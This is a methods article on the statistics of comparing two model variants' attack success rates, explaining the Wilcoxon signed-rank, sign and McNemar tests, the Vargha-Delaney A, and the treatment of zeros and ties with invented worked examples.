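# Paired non-parametric tests and the Vargha-Delaney A measure for comparing the robustness of model variants

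## What data does a robustness comparison between two model variants produce?

In a robustness comparison, researchers attack two variants of a machine-learning model and measure which resists better. The variants differ in a known way. For example, one may be a base model and the other a copy hardened against misuse, or one may be a full-size model and the other a compressed copy. Researchers run the same test cases on both and usually summarise each variant's results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attack worked. A higher ASR means the variant is less robust.

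Two such rates nearly always differ somewhat, even if only by luck. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the case-by-case differences by size, helps researchers judge whether luck alone could plausibly explain the gap. The Vargha-Delaney A measures the size of a difference as the chance that a random result from one group exceeds a random result from the other. Both methods are non-parametric, meaning they do not require the data to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Whether they suit a comparison depends on how the experimenters collected and grouped the results.

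### Items, trials and a judge

The experiment starts from a fixed list of items. An item is one test case, such as a prompt or an image, on which the experimenters attack every variant. Each attempt to attack one variant on one item is a trial. A judge then marks the trial as a success or a failure for the attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the judge as a function that takes the model's response and the original prompt and returns 1 or 0. A person can fill that role, and so can a simple text-matching rule or another language model. (Judges make mistakes, which can distort a comparison even when everything else is in order.)

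One trial per item is enough if the attack and the model behave identically every time, but language models mostly do not. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a proposed standard for evaluating language models on programming tasks, treats each output as one draw from a random process. It cites a study of 829 programming problems in which ChatGPT's code still varied at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. With several trials per item, experimenters can estimate how often the attack succeeds on that item, whereas a single trial shows only whether it succeeded once.

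All later calculations use the invented data below. A base variant and a hardened variant are each tested on the same eight items, with 20 trials per item.

| Item | Successes, base (of 20) | Successes, hardened (of 20) | ASR, base | ASR, hardened | Base minus hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10% | 0% | +10 points |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 5% | +15 points |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 25% | −5 points |
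| 4 | 10 | 6 | 50% | 30% | +20 points |
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 65% | 40% | +25 points |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 75% | 45% | +30 points |
| 7 | 18 | 11 | 90% | 55% | +35 points |
| 8 | 20 | 12 | 100% | 60% | +40 points |
| All | 86 of 160 | 52 of 160 | 53.75% | 32.5% | +21.25 points |

A positive difference favours the hardened variant. The difference is positive for seven items and negative for item 3, by a single trial out of 20. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, because at success rates of 20% to 25%, two independent sets of 20 trials typically differ by two or three successes even when the variants are equally robust.

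ASR here always means the share of successful trials, with the same number of trials for both variants. If an item instead counted as broken whenever at least one of its 20 trials succeeded, the base variant would score 8 out of 8 and the hardened variant 7 out of 8, and the gap would shrink from 21.25 points to 12.5. The two definitions measure different things, and Chouldechova and colleagues document published comparisons that mix them. An attack that succeeds with probability p on each independent trial succeeds at least once in K trials with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01 and K = 392, the number of responses per prompt in one study they re-examined, this probability is 98%, so an attack that fails on 99% of trials would almost always count as successful under the second definition.

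### Trials, items and whole runs

The same experiment yields very different sample sizes depending on whether the analyst treats the trial, the item or the whole run as the unit of analysis.

At the trial level the example holds 320 results, 160 per variant, each a plain yes or no. The number is tempting and somewhat misleading, because 20 trials on one item are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about items in general. The effect on precision shows up in the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value by chance. For the base variant's ASR of 53.75%, a calculation that treats all 160 trials as independent gives a standard error of about 3.9 points. If the eight items are the independent units, it is about 12.1 points, three times as large. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of recommendations for reporting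 test scores, describes the same trouble with questions that come in related groups: on popular benchmarks the correct standard errors can be over three times the naive ones. (The larger figure is the relevant one if the claim concerns other items of the same kind. For a claim about these eight items and no others, the choice of items adds no uncertainty.)

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in healthcare, compares an insecure single-agent design with a redesigned one. It uses 20 attack scenarios on each of five models, for 100 trials per attack type and design. The study notes that the pooled trials are not fully independent, because the same 20 scenarios recur across the models. It therefore adds a second analysis that reduces each scenario to one number per design, the count of models (out of five) on which the attack succeeded.

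That second analysis compares the variants item by item, using one summary per variant for each item. In the running example this leaves eight pairs of numbers, far fewer than 320, and the signed-rank test will be applied to these pairs. With one trial per item, the summaries are only zeros and ones, and a different test applies. *Think Before You Code* (2026), a comparison of prompting strategies for safer code generation, uses both kinds of test. It applies McNemar's test, which uses only the items where two strategies disagree, to pass-or-fail measures, and the signed-rank test to graded scores.

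A whole run is one complete pass through all the items. If the experimenters in the example had worked through the list 20 times, each variant would have 20 run scores, averaging 4.3 successes out of 8 for the base variant and 2.6 for the hardened one. The table does not record which trial belonged to which pass, so recovering the individual run scores would require the raw log, which is a reason to keep it.

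Ortin's own case study uses run scores. He ran two language models repeatedly on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, with 30 complete runs for Gemini and 67 for Qwen-Coder. The mean success rates were 93.35% and 82.38%, and every Gemini run scored higher than every Qwen-Coder run. But a run score averages over 164 problems, which cancels out most of the randomness (the standard deviations were only about 1 and 2 percentage points), and the separation does not show how many individual problems favour Gemini. Likewise, in a robustness study that reported only run scores, a hardened variant could score higher in every run and still be weaker on a sizeable minority of items.

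### Why the results of two variants rise and fall together

Some items are easier to attack than others for both variants. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses from two Llama 2 chat models thousands of times per prompt and found that the probability of success varied from prompt to prompt, with many prompts close to zero. In the invented data, the base variant's ASR ranges from 10% on item 1 to 100% on item 8, and the hardened variant's rates rise with it, from 0% to 60%. The correlation between the two variants' rates is 0.96.

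Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for the question scores of different frontier models on popular benchmarks. Those benchmarks test ability rather than resistance to attacks, so the figures are only a rough guide to robustness comparisons. One might expect scores to correlate more strongly between two variants of a single model than between two unrelated models, though a defence that blocks some kinds of item completely and leaves others untouched could weaken the correlation.

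Shared difficulty matters because it cancels when the analyst subtracts. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the item-level ASRs for the two variants, r is their correlation and n is the number of items, then the standard error of the mean difference is

√[(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂) / n].

In the example, s₁ is 34.3 points, s₂ is 21.9 points and n is 8. With r = 0.96, the standard error of the 21.25-point gap is about 5.2 points. Ignoring the pairing amounts to setting r to zero, which raises the standard error to 14.4 points because it then includes the large differences between easy and hard items. The two standard errors are about the same when r is near zero, and the paired one is larger when r is negative.

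A paired comparison matches each result of one variant with a particular result of the other, here the result on the same item. An unpaired comparison treats the results as two groups of numbers, without matching them. If the hardened column were reversed, so that item 1 had 12 successes and item 8 had none, both ASRs and every unpaired calculation would stay the same. But the hardened variant would do worse on three items instead of one, and the paired differences would range from −50 to +100 points.

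Results can also be paired by units other than a single prompt. In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), on predicting vulnerabilities in software changes, two results form a pair if they share the model, the software project and the random seed. *SkillShield* (2026), a study of defences for coding agents, pairs results by category, using 27 categories in one part and eight malware families in the other. Whole runs are usually unpaired. Ortin treats his groups of 30 and 67 runs as independent because nothing links a particular run of one model to a particular run of the other, even though both models solved the same problems.

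### The statistical vocabulary

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference. In the running example, it could be that hardening has no effect, so swapping the two variants' results on any item would not change the probability of the observed data. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as far from "no difference" as the one observed. A small p-value means that such a result would be unlikely if hardening had no effect, but it is not the probability that hardening has no effect.

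Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold, traditionally 0.05, and then call the difference statistically significant. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) describes two errors they can make, which are claiming a difference where none exists (a Type I error) and missing one that does exist (a Type II error). The threshold, chosen in advance, limits how often Type I errors occur when the null hypothesis holds. The paper equates the p-value with the probability of a Type I error, which is a common but imprecise shorthand. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. Lowering the threshold reduces Type I errors but, with the same data, also reduces power.

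An effect size measures how large the difference between the variants is. The plain gap of 21.25 points is one effect size. Others, such as A, put the difference on a common scale so that readers can compare studies that use different measures. Ortin warns that even a very small difference may become significant in a large enough sample, which is why a p-value alone cannot establish that a defence is worth having.

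A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. *Why Trust Your Agent?* tests each model with 20 attacks per attack type and design. If 4 of the 20 attacks succeed, the observed success rate is 20% and the 95% interval is roughly 8% to 42%, so the variant could be fairly robust or could be vulnerable to about two in five attacks.

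### From software testing to robustness

The practice of reporting a rank test together with A comes from research on software testing, where many tools rely on chance. A tool may generate random inputs until a program fails, and the time this takes varies from run to run. Arcuri and Briand describe three runs that find the first failure after 24, 2 and 274 test cases. The mean is 100, which is far from all three values. Rank-based methods handle such skewed data better because an extreme value counts only as the highest, however large it is.

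Arcuri and Briand wrote their guide in response to poor practice. Of 107 full-length papers from 2009 in two leading software-engineering venues and one specialised conference, they found 16 that used randomised algorithms. Only five of the 16 supported their analysis with a statistical test, only six had at least 30 runs, and none reported a standardised effect size. Arcuri and Briand also argued that researchers in this field can usually get a p-value under 0.05 by running the algorithm more often, and should therefore focus on the size of the advantage. With a longer guide in 2014, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Tests for Assessing Randomized Algorithms in Software Engineering*, they made it customary to report A alongside the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the results of two independent groups in one list.

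Work on AI systems continues this practice. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses the U test to compare a test generator with random search, and then uses A where the p-value is below 0.05. *ASTRAL* (2025), on automated safety testing of language models, runs each language model as a judge 20 times on every output and uses A to compare the judges.

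Robustness comparisons between variants produce data with a different layout, because the variants are tested on the same items and more runs do not add items. Recent studies therefore use the signed-rank test, but mostly with effect sizes other than the Vargha-Delaney A. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) compares defended variants of an AI tutor with a baseline tutor and reports the rank-biserial correlation, an effect size computed from the signed ranks. *SkillShield* also reports this correlation. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) combines the signed-rank test with an effect size r.

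*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, comes closest among these studies to the software-testing custom. For several of its comparisons, it reports signed-rank tests with Cliff's delta, a rescaled version of A (delta = 2A − 1). One comparison of two models under added image noise uses 12 pairs, matched by task suite and random seed, with mean scores of 92.7 and 89.0. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is 0.30, and the delta of 0.50 corresponds to an A of 0.75.

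## When does the Wilcoxon signed-rank test suit paired attack success rates?

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits a comparison of two variants when each item gives a graded result for both, the items are independent, and a difference of a given size means the same thing on every item. The eight pairs of ASRs in the running example can meet these conditions, though the last one needs some thought. Frank Wilcoxon proposed the test in 1945. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommended it for comparing two classifiers over several data sets, which correspond to the items in a robustness comparison.

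### The procedure

For each item, the analyst subtracts one variant's result from the other's, always in the same direction. Differences of zero need a special rule, but the running example has no zero differences. The analyst then ranks the differences by absolute size, with 1 for the smallest, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately.

| Item | Base minus hardened | Absolute size | Rank | Counts towards |
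|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 points | 5 | 1 | negative sum |
| 1 | +10 points | 10 | 2 | positive sum |
| 2 | +15 points | 15 | 3 | positive sum |
| 4 | +20 points | 20 | 4 | positive sum |
| 5 | +25 points | 25 | 5 | positive sum |
| 6 | +30 points | 30 | 6 | positive sum |
| 7 | +35 points | 35 | 7 | positive sum |
| 8 | +40 points | 40 | 8 | positive sum |

The positive ranks sum to 35 and the negative ranks sum to 1. The total is 36, which equals n(n + 1)/2 for n = 8 items.

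If hardening had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be negative or positive, whatever its size, so all 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning signs to the eight ranks would be equally likely. Only two of these give a negative rank sum of 1 or less, one with no negative signs and one in which only rank 1 is negative. Two mirror-image assignments are just as extreme in the other direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is 4/256, or 0.016. If the smaller of the positive and negative rank sums were 3, p would be 0.039, and if it were 4, p would be 0.055.

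Thirty items have more than a billion sign assignments, but software does not need to list them. Let u(n, t) be the number of ways to choose some of the ranks 1 to n so that they add up to t. Rank n is either outside the chosen group or inside it, so

u(n, t) = u(n − 1, t) + u(n − 1, t − n).

A program can build the distribution from this rule, one rank at a time. For large n, the normal distribution approximates it well. *Robot Trajectories Comparison* gives the mean of the positive rank sum under the null hypothesis as n(n + 1)/4 and its variance as n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. For eight items, the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. The approximate p-value for the running example is 0.017, already close to the exact value.

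### What the pairing contributes

The Mann-Whitney test on the same 16 numbers gives a very different answer, with a p-value of roughly 0.2. The R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the manual page for the test in the statistics language R, gives the usual definition of the Mann-Whitney statistic, which is a count of pairs. The analyst compares every result in one group with every result in the other and counts how often the first is at least as high. The example has 8 × 8 = 64 such pairs, and the base variant has the higher ASR in 44 of them, compared with 32 expected by chance. Most of these pairs compare an easy item with a hard one, so the spread between items hides the effect of hardening.

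Arcuri and Briand report the same contrast for two algorithms applied to six programs, with p = 0.699 for the unpaired test and p = 0.035 for the signed-rank test. The 0.035 must come from the normal approximation, because six differences have 64 sign assignments, so an exact two-sided p-value can be 2/64 = 0.031 or 4/64 = 0.0625 but nothing in between. R likely used the approximation because the data had ties (differences of equal size). According to an older version of the R Project manual, R at that time computed exact p-values only for data without ties. Six differences with the same sign, including two tied pairs, would give 0.035 under R's approximation. The exact p-value would then be 0.031, which leads to the same conclusion.

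The paired t-test also benefits from pairing, but it uses the differences themselves and assumes that they follow a bell curve. It gives p = 0.004 for the running example. According to lecture slides from the University of Auckland, the signed-rank test is less powerful than the t-test when the t-test's assumptions hold, and can be more powerful when they fail. For example, suppose the hardened variant had resisted all 20 trials on item 8, so that the difference was 100 points instead of 40. The variant would be more robust on that item, yet the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.004 to 0.036, because a single extreme value inflates the standard deviation. The signed-rank p-value would stay at 0.016, since the largest difference has rank 8 either way.

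For studies with three or more variants, Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which ranks all the variants on each item, followed by comparisons between particular variants. When those comparisons use average ranks, the result for two variants can depend on which others are in the study. A signed-rank test on only those two variants avoids this, but running many such tests calls for a stricter significance threshold.

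### What the null hypothesis says

The null hypothesis is that the differences are distributed symmetrically about zero. *Robot Trajectories Comparison* explains that if neither condition has an effect, the differences should fall equally often on either side of zero, and equally far from it.

This symmetry follows from the design when the two variants are equally robust on every item. If the attack has the same chance of success against both variants on an item, and each variant gets 20 independent trials, a difference of +10 points is exactly as likely as one of −10 points. This holds for both easy and hard items and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It does require the same number of trials for both variants. With 20 trials for one and five for the other, the differences on an item with a low ASR would be asymmetric even if the variants were identical.

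The test's null hypothesis is that the paired differences are symmetric about zero. Descriptions often simplify this to equal means or equal medians, which is not correct in general. For example, if hardening lowers the ASR by 5 points on 80 items and raises it by 20 points on another 20, the mean difference is zero. The 80 decreases tie for ranks 1 to 80, so each gets the average rank of 40.5, and their ranks sum to 3,240. The 20 increases take ranks 81 to 100, which sum to 1,810. The test therefore favours the hardened variant, with a p-value below 0.01. If the 20 increases were 50 points each, the ranks and the p-value would be the same, so the test would still favour the hardened variant even though its overall ASR would be 6 points higher than the base variant's.

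A significant result also doesn't show that the median difference is nonzero. Suppose hardening lowers the ASR by 20 points on 50 of 101 items, raises it by 5 points on another 50, and leaves one unchanged. The median difference is zero, but the p-value is about 0.00001 because the 50 reductions are larger than the increases and receive all the high ranks.

The test also does not compare the two variants' median ASRs. For example, if one variant has ASRs of 30%, 50% and 70% on three items and the other has 50%, 40% and 60% on the same items, both medians are 50%, but the median of the three paired differences is 10 percentage points.

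Li and Johnson (2014) trace part of the confusion to the name "signed-rank test", which statisticians have used for two distinct tests that share one statistic. One tests whether a distribution is symmetric. The other assumes symmetry and tests where the centre lies. A low p-value counts directly against a median of zero only in the second test. The documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library, defines the null hypothesis as symmetry about zero, but then draws a conclusion about the median in a worked example on the heights of corn plants, without noting the change of test.

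The assumption that differences are symmetric around some non-zero centre is often doubtful for robustness data. A defence that blocks one kind of item completely and does nothing for the rest produces a cluster of differences near zero and another far from it. The p-value is still evidence against "hardening has no effect", but it is much weaker support for a claim about the typical size of the effect.

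Analysts who do accept the symmetry can estimate the median difference by averaging every pair of differences, including each difference with itself, and taking the median of those averages. In the running example, the eight items give 36 averages, of which 35 are positive and one is negative. These counts match the rank sums because the positive rank sum always equals the number of positive averages when there are no zeros or ties. The median of the averages is 22.5 points. It estimates what the R manual calls the pseudomedian, which equals the ordinary median if the distribution is symmetric. The matching exact confidence interval runs from 7.5 to 35 points, with 96% coverage, the lowest level above 95% that eight items allow.

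### A graded result and independent items

A result is graded if it can take many values between "never" and "always". An item with 20 trials has 21 possible ASRs, which is usually enough. With one pass-or-fail result per item, every non-zero difference has the same size, so there is nothing to rank and McNemar's test is appropriate instead.

The items must be independent, and violating this condition can do far more damage. Suppose someone adds a close paraphrase of every item to the running example, and the paraphrases reproduce the original results exactly. There are now 16 differences, two of each size. The p-value drops from 0.016 to 0.0001, although the paraphrases add no new information about the variants. Real paraphrases would not agree so perfectly, but test sets often contain prompts written from one template or several versions of one request. A simple remedy is to average the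 results within each family of related items and run the test on one difference per family.

Treating trials as items causes the same problem. If an analyst paired trial 1 of the base variant with trial 1 of the hardened variant, and so on, the test would be run on 160 differences instead of eight.

### Comparable differences on a bounded scale

To rank the differences, the analyst must be able to say which of two is larger, even when they come from very different items. *Statistics and Tests* (Li, 2008), a set of seminar slides on Demšar's article, notes that the signed-rank test needs the differences to be commensurable "only qualitatively". A larger difference must count for more than a smaller one, but how much larger it is does not matter. This requirement is weaker than the t-test's, but an ASR may still fail to meet it because it cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

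In percentage points, a fall from 55% to 50% equals a fall from 5% to 0%. If an organisation expects a thousand attack attempts of each kind, both falls prevent 50 successes, and the test is right to rank them equally. An attacker who can keep trying sees it differently. At 55% the first success takes 1.8 attempts on average, and at 50% it takes 2, so hardening has achieved almost nothing. At 5% it takes 20 attempts, and at a true 0% it never comes. (A result of 0 out of 20 does not establish a true rate of zero, of course. An attack that works 13% of the time still fails 20 times in a row in about one experiment out of 16.)

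Observed ASRs also vary more by chance in the middle of the scale than near its ends. If two variants both have a true ASR of 50% on an item, their observed rates over 20 trials typically differ by about 16 points. If both have a true ASR of 2.5%, the typical difference is about 5 points. A 5-point fall is well within the noise in the middle of the scale and about the size of a typical chance difference near the floor. The floor also limits how much improvement a defence can show. If the base variant's ASR on an item is 5%, the largest possible improvement is 5 points, which will get a low rank, but the ASR could rise by up to 95 points.

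Changing the scale changes the ranks in the running example. Statisticians often convert a proportion p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, a common adjustment adds half a success and half a failure to every count. On this scale, item 1, where the ASR fell from 10% to 0%, moves from rank 2 to rank 6, and item 4, where it fell from 50% to 30%, moves from rank 4 to rank 2. The negative difference on item 3 is still the smallest, so the p-value remains 0.016.

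But suppose item 1 had gone the other way, with an ASR of 0% for the base variant and 10% for the hardened one. The negative differences then have ranks 1 and 2 in percentage points (p = 0.039), but ranks 1 and 6 in log-odds (p = 0.15). The same data are therefore significant at 0.05 only when the differences are measured in percentage points.

No statistical rule determines which scale is correct. Percentage points suit a claim about how many attacks succeed, and log-odds come closer to a claim about how much harder each item has become to break. Experimenters should choose before they see the results, because choosing afterwards gives them two chances to find a significant difference. The spacing of the scale also matters for severity scores from 1 to 5. Ranking the differences assumes that a drop from 5 to 4 is worth as much as one from 2 to 1, which the scale's designers may not have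 intended.

### Zeros

Differences of exactly zero are common in robustness data, since every attack fails against both variants on many items and every attack succeeds against both on some. A zero has no sign, so it cannot be added to either rank sum. Wilcoxon's method discards the zeros and ranks the remaining differences. In 1959, John Pratt proposed ranking all the differences, including the zeros, and then dropping the zeros' ranks.

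Pratt noticed that discarding zeros can lead to absurd results. For example, suppose 13 items with 100 trials each give differences of 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18 points in favour of the hardened variant. With the zero discarded, the two-sided p-value is 0.034. If the hardened variant does slightly worse, so that the zero becomes −1, the p-value falls to 0.027, which makes the evidence for that variant appear stronger. This happens because the new difference takes rank 1 and raises every other rank by one, which adds more to the rank sum of the eleven positive differences than to that of the two negative ones. Under Pratt's rule, the same change raises the p-value from 0.024 to 0.027, as it should.

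The two rules can differ much more when there are many zeros. Suppose we add ten items to the eight in the running example, and no attack succeeds on these ten against either variant. Pratt's rule then gives the eight non-zero differences ranks 11 to 18. These ranks are fairly similar, so the sizes of the differences matter less. The table gives two-sided p-values for the running example and two altered versions of it. The last column is for the sign test, which counts the positive and negative differences and ignores their sizes.

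| Negative differences among the eight | Wilcoxon's rule | Pratt's rule, ten zeros | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the smallest (running example) | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.070 |
| The two smallest | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.289 |
| Only the largest | 0.195 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

Pratt's rule gives the higher p-value in the middle row but the lower one in the last row and in Pratt's own example, so SciPy's description of it as the more conservative rule does not always hold.

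SciPy also offers a compromise that ranks the zeros and divides their ranks evenly between the two sums. Li's slides give an example comparing two versions of a classifier on 14 data sets. The zeros occupy ranks 1 and 2, so each side receives 1.5, and the rank sums are 93 and 12. The smaller sum is below the critical value of 21, so the difference is significant. The choice of rule hardly matters for these data because there are only two zeros. An exact calculation gives p = 0.007 with Wilcoxon's rule and 0.008 with Pratt's.

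Neither rule treats zeros as evidence that the variants are alike. If 992 items showed no difference and the other eight matched the running example, both rules would still give p = 0.016. A report should therefore state how many items were zeros, and ideally how many of those had a 0% attack success rate for both variants and how many had 100%.

### Ties and software

Ties are just as common as zeros. With 20 trials per variant, every difference is a multiple of 5 percentage points, so only 20 non-zero sizes are possible. Any study in which more than 20 items show a difference must therefore contain ties. The usual solution is to give tied differences the average of the ranks they would have occupied.

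In the reversed pairing from the previous section, the hardened variant's results run from 12 successes on item 1 down to none on item 8, and the differences are −50, −35, −25, +10, +35, +50, +85 and +100 points. The two differences of 35 points share ranks 3 and 4, so each gets 3.5, and the two of 50 points get 5.5 each. The negative rank sum is 2 + 3.5 + 5.5 = 11, and the positive rank sum is 25. Of the 256 ways to assign signs to these ranks, 47 give a negative sum of 11 or less, so the exact two-sided p-value is 94/256, or 0.37. The Mann-Whitney p-value is still about 0.2.

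The exact calculation works with ties as long as the program uses the averaged ranks. Standard tables and many older programs assume the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the ranks differ from these, the programs switch to the normal approximation, as R did for years. In March 2026 the R Project (2026) announced exact inference with ties, and the manual for version 4.6.0 describes it as the default for samples of fewer than 50 values. When the data contain ties or zeros, SciPy tries every sign assignment if there are at most 13 differences. For larger samples it defaults to the normal approximation, which may not be very accurate according to its documentation. SciPy discards zeros by default, whereas JMP, a commercial statistics program, adjusts for them by Pratt's method (*Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test*, 2021). Two teams can therefore correctly analyse the same data and report different p-values,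 so a report should name the program, its version and the rule for zeros.

Rounding errors can also break ties. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so 0.5 − 0.55 and 0.825 − 0.775 should have the same size but may differ in the seventeenth decimal place. SciPy's documentation has an example with four pairs in which this alone changes the p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. In May 2026 the R Project (2026) changed its development version to compare differences to seven significant digits by default, and added an option for differences that are almost zero. When the numbers of trials are equal, it is simpler to subtract the counts of successes instead of the rates, because whole numbers have no rounding error.

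The Auckland slides advise against rounding differences to one or two decimals, because the extra ties reduce power. R's change is consistent with this advice, because rounding to the seventh digit merges only values that were equal to begin with. Rounding to whole percentages would discard information in a study with thousands of trials per item.

### Many small gains against a few large losses

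Arcuri and Briand describe the signed-rank test as one that would favour an algorithm that is slightly better on 60% of the cases and much worse on the other 40%, which is a concern for any defence with uneven effects. With 100 cases, however, the test favours the other algorithm if every gain is smaller than every loss. The 60 gains then have the ranks 1 to 60, which add up to 60 × 61/2 = 1,830, and the 40 losses have the ranks 61 to 100, which add up to 3,220. The p-value is about 0.017.

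Their description fits the sign test. With 60 gains and 40 losses, the sign test favours the first algorithm, though the p-value is 0.057. With 200 cases in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.006, and the signed-rank test would favour the second algorithm with an even smaller p-value than it had with 100 cases.

Arcuri and Briand are right that the signed-rank test can favour frequent small gains over rare large losses, but this happens at a different threshold. If a share f of the differences are gains, and every gain is smaller than every loss, the gains make up roughly f² of the total rank sum. The gains therefore have the larger rank sum when f is above √0.5, or about 71%, however large the losses are. Below that share, the losses have the larger rank sum. In the earlier example, with 80 improvements of 5 points and 20 deteriorations of 50 points, the share of gains is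 80%, which is why the test favoured a variant with a higher overall ASR.

The choice of test depends on the claim. The sign test directly addresses the claim that the hardened variant is more robust on most items. It also works when nobody can say whether a fall from 55% to 50% is larger or smaller than a fall from 5% to 0%, because it needs only the direction of each difference. However, it usually has lower power than the signed-rank test. In the running example, seven of the eight differences are positive, and the sign test gives p = 0.070, against 0.016 for the signed-rank test. In large samples with normally distributed differences, the sign test needs about one and a half times as many items to match the signed-rank test's power. When the distribution has many extreme values, the sign test can be more powerful and may need about a quarter fewer items.

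## Which test fits when each item has one pass-or-fail result?

McNemar's test fits when researchers attack both variants once on each item and record only whether each attack succeeded. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published it in 1947. The test uses only the discordant items, on which the attack succeeds against one variant and fails against the other.

Suppose researchers attack a base variant and a hardened variant once each on 200 items, with these invented results:

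| | Attack on hardened variant succeeds | Attack on hardened variant fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on base variant succeeds | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Attack on base variant fails | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 45 | 155 | 200 |

The ASR is 30% for the base variant and 22.5% for the hardened one. Of the 35 discordant items, 25 favour the hardened variant and 10 favour the base variant.

### How the signed-rank test becomes McNemar's test

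If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the difference between the variants is +1 on 25 items, −1 on 10 items and zero on the other 165. The signed-rank test discards the zeros, which leaves 35 differences of the same size. They tie for ranks 1 to 35, so each gets the average rank of 18. The positive ranks sum to 25 × 18 = 450 and the negative ranks to 10 × 18 = 180.

The commercial statistics program Stata uses the gap between the two rank sums as its test statistic, which here is 18 × (25 − 10) = 270. Since every rank is 18, the statistic depends only on how many differences are positive and how many are negative. The signed-rank test is therefore equivalent to the sign test, which on pass-or-fail data is McNemar's test. If hardening had no effect, each discordant item would be equally likely to favour either variant, and the probability that 35 such items would split 25 to 10 or more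 unevenly, in either direction, would be 0.017.

Under Pratt's rule for zeros, the 35 differences would share rank 183 instead of 18, but the p-value would still be 0.017. Ties can make the p-value wrong when a program uses the normal approximation, because the usual variance formula assumes that all the ranks are different. For 35 differences, that formula gives a standard deviation of 61.1 and a p-value of 0.027. The correct standard deviation for 35 equal ranks is 53.2, which gives a p-value of 0.011.

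Researchers who have several trials per item should not reduce them to a single pass or fail just to use McNemar's test. In the running example with eight items and 20 trials each, suppose an item counts as broken if more than half of its trials succeed. The base variant then fails on items 5 to 8 and the hardened variant on items 7 and 8. That leaves two discordant items, and the exact p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.5.

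### Where the extra information comes from

An unpaired two-proportion test compares 60 successes out of 200 with 45 out of 200 and gives p = 0.088. It uses the same gap of 15 successes as McNemar's test but compares it with a different amount of noise. If b is the number of items on which only the attack on the base variant succeeds, and c the number on which only the attack on the hardened variant succeeds, the two chi-squared statistics are

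McNemar: (b − c)² / (b + c)

Unpaired: (b − c)² / [2N·p̄·(1 − p̄)],

where N is the number of items and p̄ is the average of the two ASRs. Both numerators are 15² = 225. McNemar's denominator is the observed number of discordant items, 35. The unpaired denominator is 77.4, which is the number of discordant items to expect if success against one variant had nothing to do with success against the other.

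In the example, the outcomes of the two attacks are closely related. Both attacks succeed on 35 items, but if the outcomes were independent, we would expect about 13.5 (0.30 × 0.225 × 200). The per-item results therefore contain information that the two ASRs do not. The next table keeps the ASRs at 30% and 22.5% and changes only the overlap. Both p-values come from the chi-squared approximation.

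| Both attacks succeed | Only on base | Only on hardened | McNemar p | Unpaired p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 items | 15 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.088 |
| 35 items (the example) | 25 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.088 |
| 14 items | 46 | 31 | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| 0 items | 60 | 45 | 0.14 | 0.088 |

In the last row, the attacks succeed on entirely different items, which would be unusual for two variants of one model. The paired test gives the higher p-value in this case.

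The same reasoning explains why McNemar's test works even when items differ greatly in difficulty. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) point out in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the test's chi-squared statistic is identical to the Mantel-Haenszel statistic. The Mantel-Haenszel test treats each item as a separate experiment with its own probability of success, then combines the results.

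Pairing can substantially reduce the number of items needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between language models on ability benchmarks. The unpaired formula required more items than the paired one in every comparison, with a median ratio of 2.15. In the 200-item example, the ratio of the two denominators is 2.2.

### Exact, mid-p and chi-squared forms

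There are four common methods for calculating the p-value for McNemar's test. In the table, k is the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The last column gives the highest Type I error rate that Fagerland and colleagues found for each method at a 5% threshold.

| Form | Calculation | p in the example | Highest Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | twice the probability that k is at most the smaller of b and c | 0.017 | 3.7% |
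| Mid-p | exact p minus the probability that k equals b | 0.011 | 4.95% |
| Chi-squared | (b − c)² / (b + c) = 6.43 | 0.011 | 5.4% |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | (\|b − c\| − 1)² / (b + c) = 5.6 | 0.018 | 3.6% |

(If b equals c, the exact p-value is 1 and the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability that k equals b.)

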